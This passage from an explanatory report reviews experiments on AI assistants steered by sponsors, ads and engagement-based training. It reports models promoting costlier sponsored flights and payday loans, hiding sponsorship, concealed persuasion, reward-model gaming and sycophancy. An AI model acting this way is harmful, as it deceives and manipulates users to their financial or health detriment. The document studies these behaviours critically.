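Two further tests used customers who were short of money. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the more expensive one in 21 percent of trials on average. When the customer could afford neither, the average rose to 32 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive ticket to 93 percent of the poorer customers. Wu and colleagues suggest that models recommended it less often in the first test because they inferred that a customer who can't pay won't buy, in which case the restraint served the deployer's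 interest in making a sale as much as it served the customer.

### Telling the assistant to serve only the customer

A deployer that wants to be fair could add a sentence to the system prompt. Wu and colleagues added "You should only act in the best interests of the customer" after the request to favour sponsors. They compared this with a version that named the website instead of the customer, and with one that asked the model to consider both equally.

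As expected, most models recommended the sponsor least when told to serve the customer and most when told to serve the website. But many fell well short of fully following the instruction. DeepSeek-R1, for example, recommended the sponsor at least 51 percent of the time for one of the two wealth groups, whatever the instruction.

Nearly every added instruction made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight much more often. The rate often exceeded 90 percent, even when the instruction was to consider only the customer. When Claude 4.5 Opus ran without reasoning, all three instructions made it recommend the sponsored flight far less often, including the one to serve the website.

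Wu and colleagues don't establish why. The system prompt contained two conflicting requests, and the GPT models may have read the second as emphasizing the first. Whatever the cause, a brokerage can't assume that a sentence about the customer's best interests cancels an earlier line about featured funds. It would have to delete that line or test the two together.

Messages from customers reduced sponsored recommendations more than the system prompt did. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added four short messages that customers might use to protect themselves. The most effective was a request for a table, about 30 tokens (word fragments) long. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average among the open-source models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. A table may work because it puts the two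 prices next to each other and leaves little room for a sales pitch. But customers have to suspect a problem before they think of asking for one.

### When the customer has already chosen

In the second experiment, the customer names the cheaper flight and asks the assistant to book it. The customer doesn't need a recommendation, so any mention of the sponsored flight delays the purchase. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how the replies described the two flights.

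The table gives results for four of the newest models in the study, with reasoning enabled. The first figure in each cell is for poorer customers and the second for wealthier ones. The last two columns count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
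| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |

The text of the paper's April 2026 version gives Claude 4.5 Opus's rates of mention as 28 and 50 percent, well below the figures in its table.

Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight more than the requested one nearly every time, and the flights' merits can't explain this. An honest comparison could sometimes favour the sponsored flight, which might leave at a better hour. But because the researchers assigned sponsors at random, the sponsored flight should come out ahead in at most half of the comparisons, and in fewer once price is considered.

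The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any reply. Most of the newer models stated the price of the sponsored flight, but Qwen-3 Next left it out in 24 percent of the replies that mentioned the flight. GPT-3.5, a much older model, left it out in 92 percent. The models failed to mention the sponsorship far more often, 65 percent of the time on average.

Claude 4.5 Opus described the sponsored flight neutrally but never told the customer why it was mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship more often than not but still promoted the flight aggressively. A ranking based on disclosure alone would put Grok first, even though it put much more pressure on customers to spend twice as much.

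Neither the system prompt nor the customer asked the models to disclose anything, so the last column measures what they leave out by default. A deployer could ask for disclosure in one sentence, but that might not help customers, because people can miss a sponsored recommendation even when it is labeled.

The customer's wealth mattered here too, but its effect varied by model. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro brought up the sponsored flight more often with wealthier customers. With reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick did so with 53 percent of poorer customers and 31 percent of wealthier ones, and Qwen-3 Next's rates were almost the same. Wu and colleagues imagine people having to pretend to be richer or poorer to get honest service from a chatbot, and which of the two would help depends on the model.

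### Homework help and payday loans

The third experiment used a milder system prompt, with an instruction to promote certain companies only "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". A model could therefore follow the instruction fully without ever mentioning a sponsor.

In one test, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve, and the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Every model tried to solve the problem every time, but many also promoted a sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25 percent of replies, Grok 4.1 Fast in 47 percent, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick in none. Reasoning tended to make promotion more common, and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 13 to 74 percent.

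In the other test, the user needed money. For example, they were a few hundred dollars short on rent, couldn't afford a younger brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their savings. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at high cost to people with few other choices and profit when borrowers get stuck in debt. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1 percent of replies. The other nine models did so in more than 60 percent, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100 percent when they used little or no reasoning.

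The loan result reflects worse on the models than the flight result. On the booking site, models that recommended the sponsor were following an explicit instruction from the deployer. In the loan case, the instruction left the model to judge whether the user would benefit, and nine out of ten models usually judged that a payday loan would benefit someone who had gambled away everything they owned. Claude's refusal shows that a model can accept a sponsor's instruction in general and still decline to apply it where it would do harm.

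GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service but usually promoted the lenders. This may be because a loan looks like an answer to a request for money, whereas a tutoring website adds nothing to a problem the model has just solved. A model that behaves well with one kind of sponsor may still behave badly with another.

### Obedience to a conflicted instruction

These rates describe how readily models carry out an instruction that works against the user, not what ChatGPT, Gemini or any airline's chatbot does for real customers. Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompts themselves and kept them to a few lines, whereas a commercial prompt may be much longer and contain rules about honesty or suitability. They also didn't test OpenAI's ads, which appear below the answer.

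On the three-part test, the experiment builds in the deployer's stake, and the second question is fairly easy to answer for the flights. An assistant with no sponsors would have little reason to pick a nearly identical flight at twice the price, so the recommendation is steering, and the customer loses several hundred dollars. The experiment shows how a model responds when a deployer tries to steer, but it doesn't measure how many deployers try. Wu and colleagues conclude that websites should answer for their chatbots' behaviour along with the companies that supply the models. This conclusion follows from how easily a prompt changed the results.

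The models are also getting old. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus all date from late 2025. Grok improved quickly on Huang and colleagues' rules, so the ranking of models on sponsorship could have changed too.

Models can also favour a company without being instructed to. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, describes an audit of code generation in which seven models systematically preferred certain providers' services and sometimes silently replaced the service the user had specified. Another study found that models ranked products linked to their owners slightly higher, by about 0.2 places, than benchmark results justified. The review identified two relevant studies of consumer health chatbots, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

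### A drug advertisement before the question

The cleanest test of an ad that merely appears near the question also comes from health. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The cases appeared either alone or immediately after a clearly labeled ad for a real drug, with the patient and treatment options unchanged. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs.

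Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6 percent of responses with an advertisement and 35 percent without one. The advertisement described the drug but didn't ask the model to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate went from 0 to 100 percent. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a treatment for heart failure.

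The ad raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models, but it had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study. All the models were the versions available in February 2026.

The advertisement mostly changed which of several acceptable treatments models preferred, so a doctor who checked the answer against clinical guidelines would find nothing wrong. It did not clearly lead models to recommend unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. When models explained their choice in their own words, responses that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7 percent of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4 percent for other responses. Only 29.9 percent of the explanations mentioned the ad, and the confidence models expressed did not change.

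This is closer to a matched comparison than the flight experiment, because the researchers changed only whether the ad was present. It also shows how a model can be steered without any instruction. The ad is there because the deployer earns money from showing it, and if the model reads it, the ad can change the model's advice even if no one at the company intended that.

Whether this could happen in ChatGPT depends on whether the model reads the ad, which the ad's label doesn't reveal. An ad that only the user sees can't affect the answer above it, but if an ad's text stays in the conversation that the model reads, it could influence the reply to the next question. The study placed a single ad directly in the prompt and asked one question per conversation, so it doesn't measure that carry-over.

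Omar and colleagues also did not test specialised medical assistants, some of which depend on advertising. For example, OpenEvidence is free for physicians because advertisers pay for it, as EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* points out. Nor did they measure whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. A clinically sound answer could still leave a patient worse off if it recommends a drug that costs her far more than an equally suitable one.

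## How far do such assistants move people's choices, and do people notice?

A model can follow a sponsor's instruction exactly and still not change what a customer chooses, because the customer can ignore its advice. To measure the effect, researchers have to give biased advice to some participants and not to others.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people discussed two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then said which one they would buy. The assistant had instructions to push one of the products subtly, without lying. The researchers estimated that about 36 percent of participants would have switched if it had pushed the other product. Thirty-nine percent of participants noticed no steering, and the assistant also influenced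 those who noticed it. But nobody bought anything, so participants lost nothing by answering carelessly. Later experiments used newer models and gave participants something to gain or lose.

### One book in five

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by the Princeton researchers Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, reports two experiments from early 2026 with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest.

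| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | At the top of each page of search results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | First in the chatbot's list, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
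| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | The same as persuasion, but the chatbot also had to conceal its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that described every book neutrally made no clear difference, since the 4.4-point gap between those two groups is within the margin of error. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points, so it changed the choice of about one participant in three. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the researchers found no significant differences between the models.

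The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but making the others look worse seems to have mattered more. When a chatbot attached caveats only to the unsponsored books, participants chose a sponsored one about 21 percentage points more often than when it treated both kinds alike. They also chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot described the unsponsored ones perfunctorily (19 points) or tailored its pitch to their tastes (12 points). These are correlations, because the models picked their tactics in response to each conversation.

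### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who had were asked to name the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the proportion of named books that were sponsored, giving a zero to anyone who had perceived no bias. In the persuasion group, the average score was 17.9 percent. It was low mainly because only 22.3 percent of people perceived bias. Of the books those people named, 80.1 percent were sponsored.

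A participant who named one promoted book and missed three others would get a full score. In the two placement groups, participants had little to notice because the only sign of promotion was the order of the books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants in the labelled group saw that a book was sponsored without concluding that the chatbot's arguments for it were biased. That group's score of 35.1 percent doesn't mean that two thirds of people overlooked the labels.

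Hiding the chatbot's persuasion made it harder to notice but less effective. Only 14.6 percent of the hidden-persuasion group perceived any bias, but the chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by just 13.8 percentage points over neutral placement, compared with 34.4 points for the chatbot that didn't have to hide its aim. More than three quarters of people didn't recognise the latter as biased either, so a deployer that only wanted to increase short-term sales would do better without concealment. Concealment would appeal more to a company worried about its reputation or about regulators.

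### A dollar or the book

Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people. If people had merely given in to the sales pitch, more of them should have taken the dollar.

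However, about two thirds of participants gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar. Most of them apparently cared little about the book they had picked, and people who are nearly indifferent are easy to sway. The test also compares the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the person would have picked without the chatbot, so it can't show whether persuasion led people to choose books that suited them less.

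The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose between book and cash again. The share who kept the book hardly changed in the search group, but fell by 3.2 percentage points with chat placement and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The third question of the test is whether the user loses or objects once told, and this is evidence that a minority objected.

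The labelled group's drop was just as large, although its members had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. They may have realised only at the end how heavily it had promoted them. Hearing researchers describe an experiment on manipulation may also have put them off a book they would otherwise have been happy to read.

### Two funds and two fees

A sponsored novel may still suit the reader. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether a chatbot can talk people into a worse choice by using two index funds, one of which was certainly worse.

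Investors in the experiment had 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. They first decided on a fixed amount to put into an index fund every period, between 15 and 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. The invented index had a 70 percent chance of rising by 30 percent in each period and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent. Only then did investors see the fees of the two providers, whose funds tracked this same index:

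- Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 percent of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3 percent of the final value.

An investor who puts in *x* units per period ends up with

(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × *G*

where *G* is a growth factor that depends only on what the index does. For someone who invests 100 units per period, provider A gives (100 − 2) × 0.91 × *G*, or 89.18 × *G*. Provider B gives (100 − 6) × 0.97 × *G*, or 91.18 × *G*.

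If the index rises in all six periods, *G* is 16.58, and the investor gets 1,479 units from A or 1,512 from B. If it falls in all six, *G* is 4.22, and the investor gets 376 units from A or 385 from B. Provider B returns more in every possible market because both amounts are multiplied by the same *G*. Economists say that B *dominates* A, so cautious and adventurous investors should make the same choice. This is rarely the case with real investments.

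For someone who invests only 40 units per period, provider A is the better choice instead. A gives 38 × 0.91 × *G*, or 34.58 × *G*, while B gives 34 × 0.97 × *G*, or 32.98 × *G*, because B's purchase fee takes a larger share of a small contribution. The two providers give the same result when the investment is about 66.7 units per period.

### Good and bad advice about the funds

In a study by Greubel and colleagues, 63.7 percent of investors who received no advice chose the better fund. Others could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which knew the fees and the amount invested. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one provider to promote but did not suggest how to do so. In another version, the chatbot appeared as a service of the investor's bank. Further groups got advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider the adviser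 had to promote. Some of these advisers were lay people, and others said they worked as financial advisers.

The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

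Compared with no advice, the neutrally presented chatbot raised the rate of good choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

The second figure understates the steering because it compares biased advice with no advice rather than with disinterested advice. When the researchers neutrally asked the same model which provider was better, it answered correctly 99 percent of the time, so a disinterested chatbot would nearly always have recommended the better fund, as the chatbot in the first column did. Compared with that chatbot, promoting the worse fund made a difference of 52.8 points.

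The chatbot's advice swayed even people who could choose well on their own. Among investors who had put in at least 67 units, 87.7 percent chose correctly without advice, but only about 48 percent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. This group had better financial literacy on average, though some may have just followed the rule of thumb that a lower management fee is better, which happened to be right for anyone investing that much.

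The same rule would have misled people who invested less. Only 28.1 percent of them chose correctly without advice, so an assistant that persuaded no one would have left most of them in the wrong fund. They gained the most from good advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 74.4 percent chose it in the neutral version and 85.6 percent in the bank's version, compared with 66.4 percent of those advised by a lay person.

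The chatbot was clearly more effective than lay advisers at promoting both the better and the worse fund. Its advantage over professional financial advisers is less certain, because that group was small and the difference was not statistically significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund. Human advisers and chatbots exchanged about the same number of messages with investors, most often one. The chatbot wrote longer replies and mentioned the fees more often, but these differences explained little of its advantage.

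GPT-5 mini also rated the transcripts for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, giving the chatbot's advice 6.2 on average and human advice 4.7. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. The results were similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the rating, which makes it less likely that they arose because GPT-5 mini favoured its own prose. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so some may have trusted the chatbot because they expected software to be good at arithmetic.

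Investors were still fairly satisfied when the chatbot gave bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot at 3.75 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

### People who knew about the conflict

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues had expected this disclosure to make people more sceptical, but it made no detectable difference. The estimate for cases where the chatbot promoted the worse fund has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the disclosure might have helped a little. Investors also didn't know how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to discount.

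Labels identifying the sponsored products in the book experiment lowered the share of people who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, so labels may still have an effect. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate experiments, about two weeks apart. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the labelled group would have chosen a sponsored book, far more than with neutral placement.

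By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. About 500 people in each of three groups discussed policy issues with a chatbot. One group saw no label, one saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and one was told that it intended to persuade them. Afterwards, 79.1 percent of the last group remembered the disclosure. The AI label added little information, since 98 percent of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to a chatbot.

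People may find it easier to resist a chatbot on a policy question, where they often already have an opinion, than on a choice between novels they have never heard of. The experiments also differed in wording and in the chatbots' goals, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warnings changed how participants saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them. The chatbot had nothing to sell, so the result is only indirect evidence about sponsored advice.

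### Ads inside everyday answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked ads into its help with tasks where people don't expect to choose a product, such as writing a cover letter. It assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and inferred the user's age, interests and personality from the chat. It then randomly picked one of ten products for the topic and mentioned it in the reply. For example, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan would get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app (Tang and Shin, 2026, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*).

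The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some used a version without ads, some a version with unlabelled ads, and some a version that put a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply containing an ad. About half of those who got the labelled version didn't notice the link, and at most four people clicked it.

Most participants who received ads noticed brand names in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertisers' links for references, so an ad can apparently make an answer look better researched. Among people using GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the experiment, those who received unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who received no ads did.

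Opinions changed when the researchers brought up advertising, and many participants then called the practice manipulative or intrusive. Some had already confronted the chatbot. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told that it wasn't, and felt lied to. Another participant asked for a cover letter for a teaching job and got one that praised the design platform Canva. Sending it would have passed the ad on to an employer.

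In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a talk at a Federal Trade Commission conference, Holtz (2026) pointed out that the sample was small, which makes it hard to interpret cases where the groups did not differ. Each combination of model and version had only about 30 people. Holtz, who disclosed a paid part-time position at OpenAI, also asked whether sponsored search results would have had the same effect. The book experiment suggests they wouldn't, at least when the chatbot is actively trying to persuade. Tang and colleagues measured opinions rather than purchases, so their experiment is more informative about what people notice than about what they buy.

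### A dearer T-shirt

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) tested whether chatbots make people spend more. Its 265 participants each got €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. When someone wanted a black T-shirt, the customised ChatGPT might ask, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?"

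All three chatbots increased spending. The customised one had the largest effect, at more than €1 on average, but the clothes people bought with it had no better user ratings on Amazon. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, since a shirt that lasts twice as long may get the same number of stars. The result therefore suggests a loss to buyers but doesn't prove one.

Steering accounted for only part of the extra spending. The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instruction to increase spending, but according to Zac and Gal, they drew attention to established brands, which tend to cost more, while Amazon's own search favoured best sellers. Comparing the customised ChatGPT with the ordinary one would isolate the effect of the steering instruction, and that difference would be smaller than the one between the customised version and search.

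Participants who used a chatbot reported less trust and found the task more difficult than those who used search, yet they spent more. This fits Werner and colleagues' finding that noticing the steering didn't protect people from it. General wariness may not help shoppers who have seen only the options the chatbot showed them.

### From the experiments to real customers

Together, the book and fund experiments show that a chatbot can change what people choose and leave them with less money. In the book experiment, sponsorship was random, so only the promotion can explain why people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with a persuasive chatbot as with search. But random sponsorship also meant that the average sponsored book was as good as any other, so the experiment can't show that anyone was worse off. The fund experiment is more artificial, but everyone who chose the worse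 fund ended up with less money than they could have had.

That cost was tiny in the experiment, so the investors had little reason to spend ten minutes checking the chatbot's arithmetic. Someone who invested 100 units per period lost between 2 and 8 pence by choosing the worse fund, and nobody could have lost more than about 13 pence.

The same kind of mistake is expensive with real savings. Suppose £10,000 grows at 5 percent a year before charges. After 30 years, it would be worth about £40,800 in a fund that charges 0.2 percent a year and about £32,400 in one that charges 1 percent. Customers might check more carefully when £8,400 is at stake, or they might rely on the assistant even more because the decision frightens them. None of these experiments involved sums large enough to show which.

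The researchers also told the chatbots to push a product, which not every deployer does. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, note that the major systems now in use keep ads visibly separate from the answers. Of the five conditions, the closest to this practice is chat placement, where the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and it hardly changed what people chose. The 61.2 percent is an estimate of what a deployer could achieve by adding an instruction to persuade. Most models would probably follow such an instruction, judging by the flight-booking tests.

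A real company might sway customers even more. The researchers picked sponsors at random, but a company could promote the products each customer is most likely to accept and keep refining its instructions by comparing sales. However, each experiment lasted only one session. Customers who regret a few purchases may stop listening to an assistant, and a brokerage that depends on repeat business would have to consider that.

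*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) offers some evidence from everyday use. It analysed browsing, search and chatbot records from people who had agreed to share them, and found that when an assistant named a brand, it could move people with no previous interest in that brand towards it. Because the researchers didn't intervene in the conversations, the records can't separate the assistant's influence from the user's own plans as cleanly as an experiment can. Someone who asks a chatbot about running shoes, for example, may be about to look at several brands anyway. The findings also concern brand mentions in general, whether or not anyone had paid for them.

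## How can training on engagement or satisfaction produce steering?

In the book and fund experiments, the chatbots pushed a product because researchers had told them to. A brokerage could get a similar result without any such instruction by training its assistant on a measure that rises when customers keep chatting or trading.

### From ratings to a reward

Developers usually turn people's comparisons of answers into a score with a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the version that Meta used for its AI characters:

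loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, chosen) − *r*(*x*, rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *r* is the score that the reward model gives a reply, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is large when the reply the rater rejected scores much higher than the one they chose, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. If the chosen reply scores one point more than the rejected one, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point less, the loss is 1.31.

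The formula contains no term for truth or for the user's interests. The reward model learns to favor whatever distinguishes the replies that raters choose. If raters tend to pick the more flattering of two equally accurate replies, the model will give flattering replies higher scores.

A company can also train a model to predict what users will do, such as send another message. It doesn't need raters for this, because its own logs record who continued and who left. A simple way to combine the two kinds of score is:

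reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × chance that the user continues

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and the company chooses it.

### When a partial answer wins

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to own her index fund. A complete reply gives the 0.2 percent yearly charge and the $10 fee for selling. A partial reply gives the yearly charge and mentions one more cost worth knowing about, without saying what it is. Raters give the complete reply 0.9 for quality and the partial one 0.8, because the partial reply is still accurate and friendly. The chance that she writes back is 0.4 after the complete reply and 0.7 after the partial one.

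| Weight *w* on continuing | Reward for the complete reply | Reward for the partial reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The complete reply scores 0.9 − 0.5*w* and the partial one 0.8 − 0.1*w*, so the partial reply scores higher when *w* is above 0.25. In that case, training teaches the assistant not to mention the $10 fee.

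A tiny difference in reward can produce a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). A higher β means that training favours high-reward replies more strongly. At *w* = 0.3, the partial reply gets a reward of 0.77 and the other gets 0.75. If the assistant gave each reply half the time before training, it will give the partial one 55 percent of the time afterwards when β is 10, and 88 percent when β is 100.

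Shapira and colleagues also prove that if a fraction *p* of the model's replies showed some behaviour before training, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the behaviour was very rare. Training of this kind mostly amplifies habits a model already has.

Nobody at the brokerage told the assistant to leave the fee out of its reply, but somebody chose the weight *w*. If the brokerage would have set *w* to zero had it earned nothing from longer conversations, the partial reply is steering. But the brokerage might have chosen the same weight even with nothing to gain, because it sincerely but wrongly believed that customers write back when a reply has helped them. The partial reply would then be an error that happens to make the brokerage money, though the customer would lose the same information.

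### Meta's social characters

Few companies describe how they train on engagement, but Nie and colleagues give a detailed account of 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. They contrast these characters, which are meant for entertainment and companionship, with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful.

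Annotators read conversations and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. A preference model trained on these rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback.

In the end, Meta used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used them only to select training data. The system generated several replies to a real conversation, scored them, and kept the best one if its score was high enough. Meta then trained the chat model to imitate those replies.

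Meta avoided rewarding the chat model directly for these predictions because they were easy to exploit. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, waiting instead for the concrete answer that followed, so the model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. At the brokerage, the bias against questions would penalise "When do you expect to need the money?", which is the most useful sentence in the honest reply about the index fund.

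Meta tested each new version by randomly giving it to some users and the current version to others for seven days. It measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters during the week, and *depth*, the average amount of use among those who used them. Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased both, with the largest gains being 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Some of the increase came from unrequested images, which characters could send from version 10 onward when the model predicted that they would enrich the chat. Breadth rose by a further 2.1 percent with that version, which also included other changes.

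Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. But breadth rose by only 0.05 percent, and depth fell by 2.9 percent. The model also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model overrated, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

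Meta noticed this failure because engagement fell. If the model had instead learned to keep people chatting in a way that left them worse off, it would have passed the same test.

Nie and colleagues also checked each version for safety violations, needless refusals, a preachy tone and performance on standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding. None of the measures they list for judging each version covers users' welfare, such as whether people felt less lonely or later wished they had stopped sooner. This omission doesn't prove the characters harmed anyone, and someone who chats with a fictional pirate for fun may want it to be engaging. The same training would be harder to defend in an assistant that people consult about money or health.

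### Hearts for a general assistant

Meta has also tried training on users' reactions in Meta AI, its general assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people leave on replies, at a rate of about one per thousand messages. They trained a model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

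| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, so the assistant lost a good deal of helpfulness for a small absolute gain. A reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences scored helpfulness. Han and colleagues considered the middle version a healthy balance.

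Replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye for no reason. In one example, a user kept typing gibberish, and the assistant answered each message with a goodbye.

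Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, the opposite of what the companion apps did when people tried to leave. Rewarding hearts made this assistant end conversations early, but rewarding continued conversation would probably have made it prolong them. So a company that learns from its users still decides which way the assistant nudges them when it chooses which signal to reward.

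Meta's stake may have influenced that choice. Han and colleagues selected hearts partly because they correlated with whether a new user was still active in the second week. The odds of this were 8 percent higher when the share of replies that earned a heart on the user's first day was 10 percentage points higher. But the researchers also wanted a signal that was plentiful and easy to interpret, and a company with no interest in retention might have picked hearts for those reasons.

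### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

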